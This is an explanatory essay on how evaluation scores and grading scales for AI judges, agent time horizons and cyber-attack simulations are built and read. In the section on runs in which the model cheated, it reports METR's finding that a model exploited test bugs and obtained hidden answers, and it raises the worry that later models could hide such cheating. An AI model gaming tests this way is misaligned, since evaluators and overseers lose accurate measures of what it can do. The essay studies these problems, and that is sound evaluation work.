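| | Grade frequencies, shared improvement | Grade frequencies, no change | Links between criteria, shared improvement | Links between criteria, no change |
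|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.119 | 0.322 | 0.089 | 0.206 |
| SciBench | 0.076 | 0.314 | 0.043 | 0.070 |
| HealthBench | 0.142 | 0.106 | 0.149 | 0.080 |

The model was clearly useful for mathematics and science, though its errors were larger than sampling noise would explain. For health questions, its predictions were worse than assuming no change. Cole suggests that training on such varied clinical tasks may improve performance on some criteria but not others. The failure on health questions weakens the conclusions about what real improvement looks like, but not the theorem about stretches, which requires normal scores but not a shared factor.

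Cole constructed all 14 stretches, so nobody has shown that ordinary training produces one. Cole also carried out ten training runs that rewarded good presentation and penalized sound reasoning. In all ten, the verdicts departed from the pattern of ordinary improvement, so a monitor had something to detect.

Cole then searched collections of replies in four ways for a natural case in which accuracy fell but the verdicts still matched ordinary improvement, and found none. The nearest case raised the reward by 3.1 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 4.4, short of the 5-point minimum Cole had set, and its verdicts didn't match ordinary improvement closely enough either. The searches mostly selected or reweighted existing replies, so they don't rule out such a case in a model trained for longer or on other tasks.

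Cole also used only one judge and didn't validate it. When Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a model of similar size with five different judges in *Judging the Judges*, the resulting scores varied substantially. Another judge might use the middle grade more or less often than Cole's did, which would make a stretch easier or harder to see with three grades.

### Partial credit in the reward and in the records

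Cole recommends keeping at least three grades and giving half credit for the middle one. This clearly helps in training. Suppose none of eight replies meets a criterion but four partly meet it. With pass or fail, all eight score zero, so the criterion gives GRPO no basis for favoring any of them. With half credit, the four better replies score 0.25 above the average, and training reinforces them.

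Half credit also creates a new way to earn reward. In the example, moving the scores closer to the pass mark raises the average reward from 0.50 to 0.62, although no more replies pass. This is an improvement if an incomplete warning is much better than none. It is a problem when a partly met requirement is worthless to the user, such as a calculation that is correct except for its result. The developers of Step-DeepResearch merged the grades partly to stop their model from exploiting low-quality output.

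Partial answers can still earn credit after the grades are merged if the judge mistakes them for complete ones. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which a judge had passed a criterion that all three stronger judges rejected. In 36% of these cases, the criterion had several parts and the reply met only some. A middle grade would let the judge mark such replies as partial, but only if it noticed the missing part.

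The ranking of judges also depends on how the middle grade is counted. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests how well judges assess an AI agent's use of software tools, with verdicts of 0, 0.5 and 1. When it reduced these to two grades, the new ranking had almost no correlation with the original (0.03). But it counted every 0.5 as the correct verdict, which favored the judges that gave 0.5 most often. Counting every 0.5 as wrong would have favored those that gave it least often.

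For some purposes, reducing a judge's grades to pass or fail loses little. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combined the scores of several imperfect judges to pick the best of a set of answers. Reducing each judge's continuous score to yes or no made only a modest difference to how often the chosen answer was right, and was more robust when there were few labelled examples. The study doesn't show whether two grades are enough for the different task of noticing that a model's failures have become worse.

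A developer can base the reward on pass or fail and still store the judge's original three-level grades for monitoring. In the medical example, the model would get no credit for incomplete warnings, but the developer would see the share of replies with no warning at all rise from 31% to 50%.

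## How many grades to ask a judge for

A developer who stores a judge's three-level grades can merge them into pass or fail later. Many developers instead ask the judge for pass or fail from the start, or for a score out of 5, 10 or 100. The judge may behave differently when the scale changes, so asking for fewer grades may not give the same results as merging them afterward.

### Why asking for fewer grades is not a merge

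Merging five grades into two after the judge has graded lets a person choose the cutoff without changing the judge's assessment of each reply. Asking the judge for only pass or fail leaves the cutoff to the judge and removes the middle grade it could have given a doubtful reply.

Suppose a judge reads 100 replies, 50 sound and 50 faulty. The next table shows invented results from asking the judge to give each reply one of five grades and, separately, a pass or fail.

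| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Fail | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound replies | 0 | 5 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Faulty replies | 10 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 40 | 10 |

A developer has to keep or discard each reply and loses 1 for each mistake. The total loss is 20 with the pass-or-fail verdicts but at least 30 with the five grades, because half of the 40 replies graded 3 are sound and half are faulty.

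If the loss from discarding a sound reply is 5 instead of 1, the five grades are better. The pass-or-fail verdicts are then useless, because discarding the failed replies would mean a loss of 50 and keeping them a loss of 40, so the developer keeps everything, for a total loss of 50. With the five grades, the developer discards the ten replies graded 1, all of them faulty, and the total loss falls to 40. Neither set of results is a garbling of the other, so Blackwell's theorem gives no reason to prefer the finer one.

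Real judges change their ratings with the scale. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten language models rate the toxicity or positivity of about 500 sentences on scales of 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. They converted all the ratings to the 1 to 7 scale, so a judge that treated the scales as interchangeable would have the same average on each. Changing only the scale moved the average by up to 0.93 points.

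Most of the movement came from the scale of −3 to 3, on which the judges rated toxicity 0.31 points higher than people did. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the judges probably treated zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint of the scale. Without that scale, the toxicity ratings differed by only 0.07 points on average.

### Three ranges of numbers

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Six language models scored 5,497 items from six benchmarks on each scale. Twelve graduate students also scored 150 of the items, 25 from each benchmark, on all three scales, in sessions about a week apart.

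The researchers measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, which compares the differences between items with the differences between raters. They write the score that rater $j$ gives item $i$ as

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ is how far the item lies from it, $\beta_j$ is how generous the rater is, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ covers everything else. If the last three have variances $\sigma_\alpha^2$, $\sigma_\beta^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, the intraclass correlations for a single rater and for the average of $k$ raters are

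$$\text{ICC}_1 = \frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{\sigma_\alpha^2+\sigma_\beta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{ICC}_k = \frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{\sigma_\alpha^2+(\sigma_\beta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2)/k}.$$

An intraclass correlation of 1 means the raters agree perfectly. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this measure counts a constant difference between raters as disagreement. If one rater gives three items scores of 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 2, 3 and 4, their ordinary correlation is 1 but their intraclass correlation is 0.67.

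The middle columns of the next table show how well the six models' average agreed with the twelve people's average. The last two columns show how reliable each group's average was on the 0 to 5 scale.

| Material | Agreement, 0–5 | Agreement, 0–10 | Agreement, 0–100 | Reliability of models | Reliability of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 | 0.969 | 0.978 |
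| Moral decisions (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 | 0.957 | 0.949 |
| Toxic language (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 | 0.573 | 0.930 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 | 0.820 | 0.881 |
| Open questions (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 | 0.632 | 0.899 |
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 | 0.944 | 0.957 |

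The 0 to 5 scale gave the best agreement between judges and people overall and on four of the six benchmarks. Its lead over 0 to 100 is small, and with 25 items per benchmark, chance could explain many of the smaller differences. The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of scale. On the 0 to 5 scale, agreement with people was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for Mistral 7B, the smallest model.

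The poor result for the 0 to 10 scale may be due as much to the people as to the models. Reliability among the six men fell from 0.904 on the 0 to 5 scale to 0.836 on the 0 to 10 scale, but it hardly changed among the six women.

Each model's scores also differed between scales. Li, Zhao and colleagues converted the scores to a common range and measured how well each model's scores agreed across the three scales. The intraclass correlation averaged 0.949 for toxic language but only 0.740 for open questions, where Mistral's was 0.479. The models ran at a setting that adds some randomness to their replies, so some of this disagreement might have appeared even between two runs on the same scale.

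### Why the pooled figures hid weak benchmarks

The models' reliability was 0.944 over all 150 items but only 0.573 for summaries and 0.632 for open questions. Li, Zhao and colleagues call this a "reliability illusion" and explain that the benchmarks with clear answers dominate the pooled figure.

Pooling can also raise an intraclass correlation by increasing the differences between items. Suppose the items within each of two benchmarks have a variance of 1, and the raters' errors also have a variance of 1. The intraclass correlation for a single rater is then 0.5 on each benchmark. If the benchmarks' average scores are 4 points apart, pooling them adds 4 to the variance between items, and the correlation rises to 5/6, or 0.83. This increase comes entirely from the raters scoring one benchmark higher than the other, since they are no better at telling a good summary from a bad one.

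For the same reason, a low intraclass correlation doesn't always mean large errors. On the 0 to 5 scale, the average gap between models' and people's scores was 8.5% of the range for open questions and 13.0% for toxic language, even though the correlation was much lower for open questions. If most answers deserve similar scores, even small errors can change their order. A developer choosing between similar answers needs the correlation, but the average gap may matter more to one who only wants a rough score.

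The averages of six models are also more reliable than the single judge many developers use. By the formulas above, a reliability of 0.573 for six models corresponds to about 0.18 for one.

### The number of grades

Li, Zhao and colleagues let people and models use fractions on every scale, so their study tests the range of numbers rather than the number of grades. With one decimal place, a scale of 0 to 5 has 51 possible scores. The success of that scale therefore isn't evidence that a judge should have few grades.

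Vaugrante and Hagendorff come closer to testing the number of grades. The examples in their prompts used whole numbers on every scale except 0 to 1, where they had two decimals. The average error per sentence was slightly lower on the two finer scales (0.44 points) than on the two coarser ones (0.55). Some of that gap may come from the −3 to 3 scale, which is in the coarser group and has a misleading zero. Rounding may explain some of the rest, because the human ratings were averages of 10 or 15 people and could fall between whole numbers. Rounding the exact human average to a whole number would itself produce an error of about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale.

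*PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots misuse what they remember about users, tested rubrics with five to ten grades before settling on five. Three judges scored 30 replies with each rubric. They agreed exactly on 40% of replies with five grades and on 13% with ten. Part of this drop is expected, since judges choosing at random would also agree less often with ten grades. But the spread between the judges, measured as a share of the scale, was also smallest with five grades. This is a reasonable basis for choosing one benchmark's rubric, but 30 replies are weak evidence about judges in general.

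### The case for pass or fail

In *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025), the engineer Hamel Husain recommends using only two grades. Husain argues that the difference between a 3 and a 4 is subjective, so different people apply it inconsistently. People also choose middle grades to avoid hard decisions, and establishing a difference between two sets of ratings takes a larger sample. Grading pass or fail forces a decision and takes less time. To track gradual progress, Husain would count how many of five expected facts a reply contains instead of grading its accuracy from 1 to 5.

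Husain offers no data for these claims, and the one about sample size is doubtful. If scores are normally distributed and two models differ slightly, comparing their pass rates takes at least 1.57 times as many replies as comparing their average scores. Pass-or-fail grading therefore needs a smaller sample only if asking for finer grades raises the standard deviation of the judge's scores by more than about a quarter.

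Cole recommends keeping a third grade because it can identify replies that are partly right, though it can also mean that the judge is avoiding a choice. A judge with only two grades will put some of the partly right replies in each, and nobody will be able to find them again.

A higher rate of agreement between a judge and a person is not in itself a reason to prefer pass or fail to a finer scale, because merging grades can raise agreement without making the verdicts more informative. *PersistBench* compared its judge with a person on 52 replies. The two gave the same grade out of five for 54% of the replies. When these grades were merged into acceptable and failing, the two agreed on 79%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.57 for the two merged grades, while a version that gives partial credit for near misses was 0.63 for the original five.

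Pass or fail doesn't remove subjectivity either. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had their ten judges mark 600 answers to very hard questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer in view. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. With a short prompt, 81% of their mistakes were wrong answers that they accepted, and with a long, detailed prompt only 52% were. For 600 answers and 21 mistakes, that means accepting about 17 wrong answers with the short prompt and 11 with the long one, while rejecting about 4 and 10 right ones. If accepting a wrong answer costs ten times as much as rejecting a right one, the short prompt costs nearly half as much again, although the accuracy is almost the same. (The accuracy itself may be flattering, because the researchers took the judges' own verdict as the truth wherever at least 90% of the judge and prompt combinations agreed.)

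*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, partly tests Husain's proposal to replace a scale with separate checks. It compares five ways of having a language model grade essays, biology answers and replies to harmful requests. Giving the model the whole rubric at once worked best. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse, though going through a list of items may help small models or tasks with long lists of requirements. These results are evidence against splitting a rubric by default, but not against pass-or-fail grading itself.

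A direct test would have the same judge give both pass-or-fail verdicts and finer grades on the same replies. None of the three studies that varied the scale did this. A developer can run a small version by having experts label 200 replies and asking the judge for both kinds of judgment on each. The developer would use half of the replies to choose the best cutoff for the finer grades, then compare the losses from the two methods on the other half.

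### Splitting one harm score into two

Experts can also disagree because a single scale covers several questions. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much help language models give with dangerous requests in 12 fields, from chemistry to law. For 173 requests and replies, three doctoral students in the relevant field each rated the reply's overall harmfulness from 1 to 5 and two components of it from 1 to 4. Executability is how close the reply comes to a workable plan, and net new risk is how much it adds to what people can easily find elsewhere.

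The researchers measured agreement by Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between the experts and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

| Rating | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Overall harm | 0.568 |
| Executability | 0.811 |
| Net new risk | 0.768 |
| Composite score | 0.832 |

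The experts rated overall harm last, after checking the facts and rating both components, so they had considered the same questions. They largely agreed on the answers but still disagreed about overall harm. Li, Xiong and colleagues conclude that the experts weighted the two components differently. The rubrics could also explain the disagreement. Each level of executability and net new risk had a description, while the levels of overall harm had only labels such as "moderate harm" and "high harm". Better descriptions might have improved agreement on the single score too.

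The composite score combines the two components by a fixed formula:

$$S = H \cdot R \cdot \frac{E+N}{8}.$$

$E$ is executability, $N$ is net new risk, and $H$ is the severity of the request, from 1 to 5. $R$ is 0 if the model refused and 1 if it answered. Three language models set $H$ by majority vote, following written rules.

Part of the high agreement on the composite is probably automatic, for the same reason that pooling raised the intraclass correlation. Suppose that, on each of two requests, one expert's ratings for $E$ and $N$ add up to 5 and another's add up to 6. Their composites are 0.63 and 0.75 for a request with a severity of 1, and 3.13 and 3.75 for one with a severity of 5. The experts' sums differ by one point on both requests, but the much larger gap between the requests makes the experts appear to agree well.

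The formula also merges what the experts had separated. An answered request can receive any of 80 combinations of $H$, $E$ and $N$, but these produce only 23 different scores, so three very different replies can all score 2.5.

| Reply | Severity | Executability | Net new risk | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workable plan from common knowledge | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Rare knowledge without a workable plan | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
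| Weak reply to a graver request | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |

A developer deciding which information to remove from training data would care most about the reply with rare knowledge, while one deciding whether to block detailed instructions would start with the workable plan. Adding the component ratings is also questionable if a reply increases danger only when it is both workable and hard to find elsewhere, because a high rating on one makes up for a low rating on the other in the total.

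Averaging the composite over all requests also merges how often a model refuses with how harmful its answers are. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest average of the 31 systems tested, 0.60, because it refused 82% of the requests. When it did answer, its average was 3.37, one of the highest. GPT-5.4 refused only 19% and averaged 1.44 overall and 1.78 when it answered. The overall average favors o3 as long as it keeps refusing. But when o3 ran as a research agent that could search the web, it refused only 45%, and its overall average rose to 1.60, above GPT-5.4's 1.44.

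Li, Xiong and colleagues also used the two components to improve an automatic judge. They changed critical values in 200 replies so that the procedures would no longer work. The automatic composite score fell by 27%, while the scores from judges that gave only one harm score hardly changed. This seems to conflict with the RAND finding that splitting a rubric makes model judges worse. But the *SciHazard* judge also searched for evidence and checked each reply against a list of requirements, and those steps may explain its success more than the split does.

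### Highest severity and number of risks

One medical rubric combines its ratings without weights. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, Doshi (2026) had three language models judge replies to 200 questions from real patients. The judges looked for six types of risky language, such as specific doses, instructions to start or stop a treatment, and overconfident claims. They rated each type from 0 to 5 by the harm that could follow if the patient acted on it. A reply's overall risk is the highest of its six ratings, and a second figure counts the types present.

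Taking the highest rating applies the worst-category rule to a single reply, so several mild risks can't outweigh a grave one. It requires only that a 4 be worse than a 3, whatever the type of risk. The *SciHazard* formula also requires the steps between grades to be equal, because it adds and multiplies them. Doshi's two figures give the highest rating and the number of risk types, so a reply with one risk rated 5 gets a 5 with one type, and a reply with five risks each rated 2 gets a 2 with five types.

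But the two figures don't show which types are present or how severe they are, apart from the worst one. A reply with ratings of 4, 4 and 4 gets the same two figures as one with 4, 1 and 1.

As with the worst-category rule for hazards, a mistake on any one type can decide the overall rating. In Doshi's results, Krippendorff's alpha for severity was 0.71 for doses but only 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for high-risk medicines. For the overall rating it was 0.48, so the combined rating was less reliable than the ratings for four of the six types, the opposite of what happened in *SciHazard*.

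Doshi used the rubric to compare three general models with three adapted for medicine. Average overall risk was similar for all six, between 1.24 and 1.43. The separate ratings showed that BioMistral, a Mistral model trained further on medical texts, mentioned high-risk medicines less dangerously than a general Mistral model but made more severe overconfident claims. A clinic that checks every prescription might accept the general model's weakness more readily than BioMistral's. It would need the separate ratings to choose, but the judges agreed least on these two types, and Doshi has not yet published a comparison with clinicians' ratings.

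## Agent tasks scored as success or failure

A program can often check whether an AI agent completed its task, so the test doesn't need a judge, and the result is usually success or failure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, combines many such results into one figure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete half the time.

### From single runs to a time horizon

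*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a skilled person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. For most tasks, the researchers timed professionals and used the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times.

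Kwa and colleagues converted the scores on some tasks to success or failure, with a cutoff at human level. For seven research engineering tasks, the cutoff was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. An agent that just missed it got the same mark as one that achieved nothing. One of their main findings was that OpenAI's o3 was ahead of the long-run trend. The merge doesn't explain this, because o3 was also ahead when they used the original scores.

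The researchers then fit a curve to each model's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\left(\beta(\log h - \log t)\right).$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the model's horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is 50%, and $\beta$ sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. This is item response theory with human working time in place of an estimated difficulty.

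The 50% horizon for o3 was about 110 minutes. Horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. If the ratio for o3 was five, its 80% horizon was 22 minutes, and its chance of success on the curve is 64% for a 55-minute task and 23% for a task of a little over seven hours.

A 50% success rate can also hide large differences between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again doesn't help a user whose task is in the group that always fails.

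Measuring how long tasks take humans involves a similar choice. Of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks, only 286 succeeded, and the failures don't count towards a task's length, even though someone giving up after ten hours is evidence that the task is long. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%, but the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. These choices therefore matter little for estimating how fast models are improving, but they could matter for comparing a single model with a fixed limit.

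Equal ratios between time horizons don't represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

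### Runs in which the model cheated

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, some runs fitted neither success nor failure because the model had cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task doesn't allow. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

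Cheating is a third outcome, like "no answer" on a factual test. METR's standard method is to count it as failure.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon, hours | 95% interval, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discarded | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 | Not given |

Each of the three ways of handling runs in which the model cheated depends on a different assumption about what it could have done honestly. Counting these runs as failures assumes that the model would have failed all of those tasks, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have completed them all. Discarding them assumes that it would have done as well as in its honest runs on tasks of similar length, which is doubtful because a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest.

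An invented example shows how the choice can have such a large effect. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at one-hour tasks and completes nine honestly. In ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly twice and cheats six times.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate on 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 2 of 10 | 5.5 |
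| Discarded | 2 of 4 | 16 |
| Counted as successes | 8 of 10 | About 1,830 |

In the last row, the success rate is still 80% on the longest tasks, so the curve reaches 50% only at much longer task lengths. The horizon then depends almost entirely on the curve's shape beyond the data.

METR didn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. The result depended heavily on which runs the reviewers identified as cheating and how they counted them. Discarding those runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR also regards its task suite as unreliable above 16 hours, which rules out the two higher estimates and much of the interval around the lowest. The wording of the tasks and prompts may have affected how often the model cheated, so some of the spread could be due to the test rather than the model.

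The best way to score a cheating run depends on the decision. For a customer who needs working software, a run that only fools the tests is a failure. An evaluator who wants to know the most the model could do can't count it as a failure, because the model might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible. Someone deciding how closely to supervise the model needs to know the share of runs that involved cheating. All three could use a report that listed honest successes, honest failures and cheating runs separately for each range of task lengths.

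A low rate of detected cheating may not be good news. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehavior, since it might have learned to hide it. "No cheating detected" includes both honest runs and runs where the model hid its cheating, and no rule for counting the detected runs can separate the two.

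### Whether the spread affected METR's judgment

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research and development and did not reach the highest risk level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities led METR to believe that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones on software and research tasks.

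The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, but this difference didn't change the judgment, because METR had set all three estimates aside. Without the other evidence, the choice of treatment could have determined the judgment. Kwa and colleagues used a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, as a marker for AI that might transform society or do catastrophic harm. METR did not apply that marker to GPT-5.6 Sol, but if it were applied, the model would fall below it at 11.3 or 71 hours and above it at 270. The interval around the middle estimate extends far above and below the marker.

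The spread did weaken the basis for the judgment. In an earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. Even the upper end was below six hours, so METR's own measurement supported its view that the model posed little risk. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had to rely on the developer's scores and on the trend. A trend-based argument is weakest when a model departs from the trend, and the test should have been able to detect such a departure.

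OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

There is still no strong reason to think the judgment was wrong. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6's horizon and below Claude Mythos's. Later figures from real research also suggest that full automation was some way off. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. These are the developer's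 own estimates for a changing set of agents, but they imply a horizon of only a few hours for this work, shorter than the lowest of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Part of the difference may come from the kind of task that a program can score. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatically scored tests favor clear-cut tasks over the messier ones in real work. METR has also found evidence of this. Agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. Code that passed every automatic check could still be too badly documented or organized to use.

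METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used in their November update (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks are more like research, but scoring them takes human judgment and brings back the problems of grading with a scale.

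"Would not fully automate AI research" is also a coarse verdict. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR reported in November that Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress in one year, that most of the acceleration was due to AI, and that human researchers remained in control. A yes-or-no answer on full automation would be "no" both for Anthropic's models and for models that gave researchers no help. A government that wanted to know how long it had to prepare would need to tell these cases apart.

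### Steps completed in a simulated attack

Partial progress matters most when a model has never completed the task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a later version of that model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

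| Model | Attempts completed | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |

Counting only completions would have given every model before Mythos Preview a score of zero. Opus 4.6, which got halfway on average, would have looked no more capable than a model that couldn't take the first step. The step count gave defenders a reason to prepare before any model had finished.

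Step counts also help because there were only ten attempts. If Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview had been equally likely to finish, all three completions would still have gone to Mythos about 11% of the time. Mythos's average lead of six steps makes it more likely that it was better. The improvement from 3 to 6 completions could also easily be chance, since the later of two equally capable versions would lead by at least that much about 18% of the time.

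But an average number of steps doesn't show whether a model can finish. A model that stopped after step 22 in every attempt would have the same average as the first version of Mythos Preview without ever completing the attack. Mythos Preview's three completed attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven unfinished ones averaged about 18, only slightly more than the average for Opus 4.6. So much of its lead came from the attempts it completed.

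Only a full completion shows that the model can do every step and link them all in one attempt. A model could improve from 16 steps to 25 and still be unable to do the 26th. If the harm comes mainly at the end of an attack, the first 25 steps might do little damage, and a developer deciding on access would care more about the completion rate than the average number of steps completed.

The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview matters less to an attacker who can try repeatedly than to one with a single chance. If each independent attempt has a 30% chance of success, at least one of five succeeds 83% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, at least one succeeds 99% of the time. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and prevent another. AISI's simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even completing it shows only that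 a model can attack a small, weakly defended network once it has access.

A model can also fail before it reaches the part of a test that evaluators care about. In AISI's second simulation, which concerns industrial equipment, the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the sections on ordinary office computing and didn't finish. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A score of "failed" would have put a model that lacked that ability in the same category as one that never got to use it. The later version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

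Success-or-failure scores become uninformative again when models nearly always succeed. On AISI's separate set of narrower cyber tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, even with a strict limit on how much text it could process. Without that limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate time horizons. Grades for partial progress can't help, because hardly any attempts end in partial success. Longer or better-defended tasks could help, and AISI is developing both.

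### The dispute over sudden abilities

AI researchers had earlier disagreed about whether abilities appear suddenly or only seem to because tests ignore partial progress. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. This worried safety researchers because a larger model might gain a dangerous ability without warning.

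Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a paper from 2023, argued that most such jumps came from the choice of score. Language models produce text in small units called tokens. If an answer has $L$ tokens, all of them must be right, and each is right with probability $p$ independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{whole answer right}) = p^L.$$

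The next table gives the result for ten tokens and, for comparison, for a task of 32 steps.

| Chance of getting each token or step right | Wrong tokens in ten, on average | All ten tokens right | All 32 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% | 3% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% | 19% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the share of fully correct answers rises from 11% to 60%. This contrast grows with the number of tokens or steps. Small tests increase it further by making weak models look completely unable to do the task. If a model gets each token right half the time, about one in 1,000 of its ten-token answers is fully correct, and it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test.

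Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on arithmetic problems with GPT-3 models of several sizes. When they scored whole answers, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When they counted wrong tokens in the same answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. Testing on more questions showed that even the smaller models did better than chance. They also reviewed claims of emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that over 92% of them involved one of two scores. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches the reference answer, and the other only if the model's preferred option is correct.

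Tokens aren't independent, and neither are the steps of an attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failed step, a model averaging 16 steps would finish about 22% of the time, and one averaging 22 steps about 46%. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and finished none of its ten attempts, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three of ten. Ten attempts per model are too few to reject these assumptions, but both results fit an attack in which a few steps are much harder than the others. If so, an evaluator who relied on average step counts could expect models to complete the attack sooner than they will.

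Later research suggests that the scores don't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, performance began to improve markedly only once their prediction error fell below a certain level. The same turning point appeared in accuracy and in two continuous scores, including the probability the model gave the correct option. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports sudden changes that appear together in several continuous measures.

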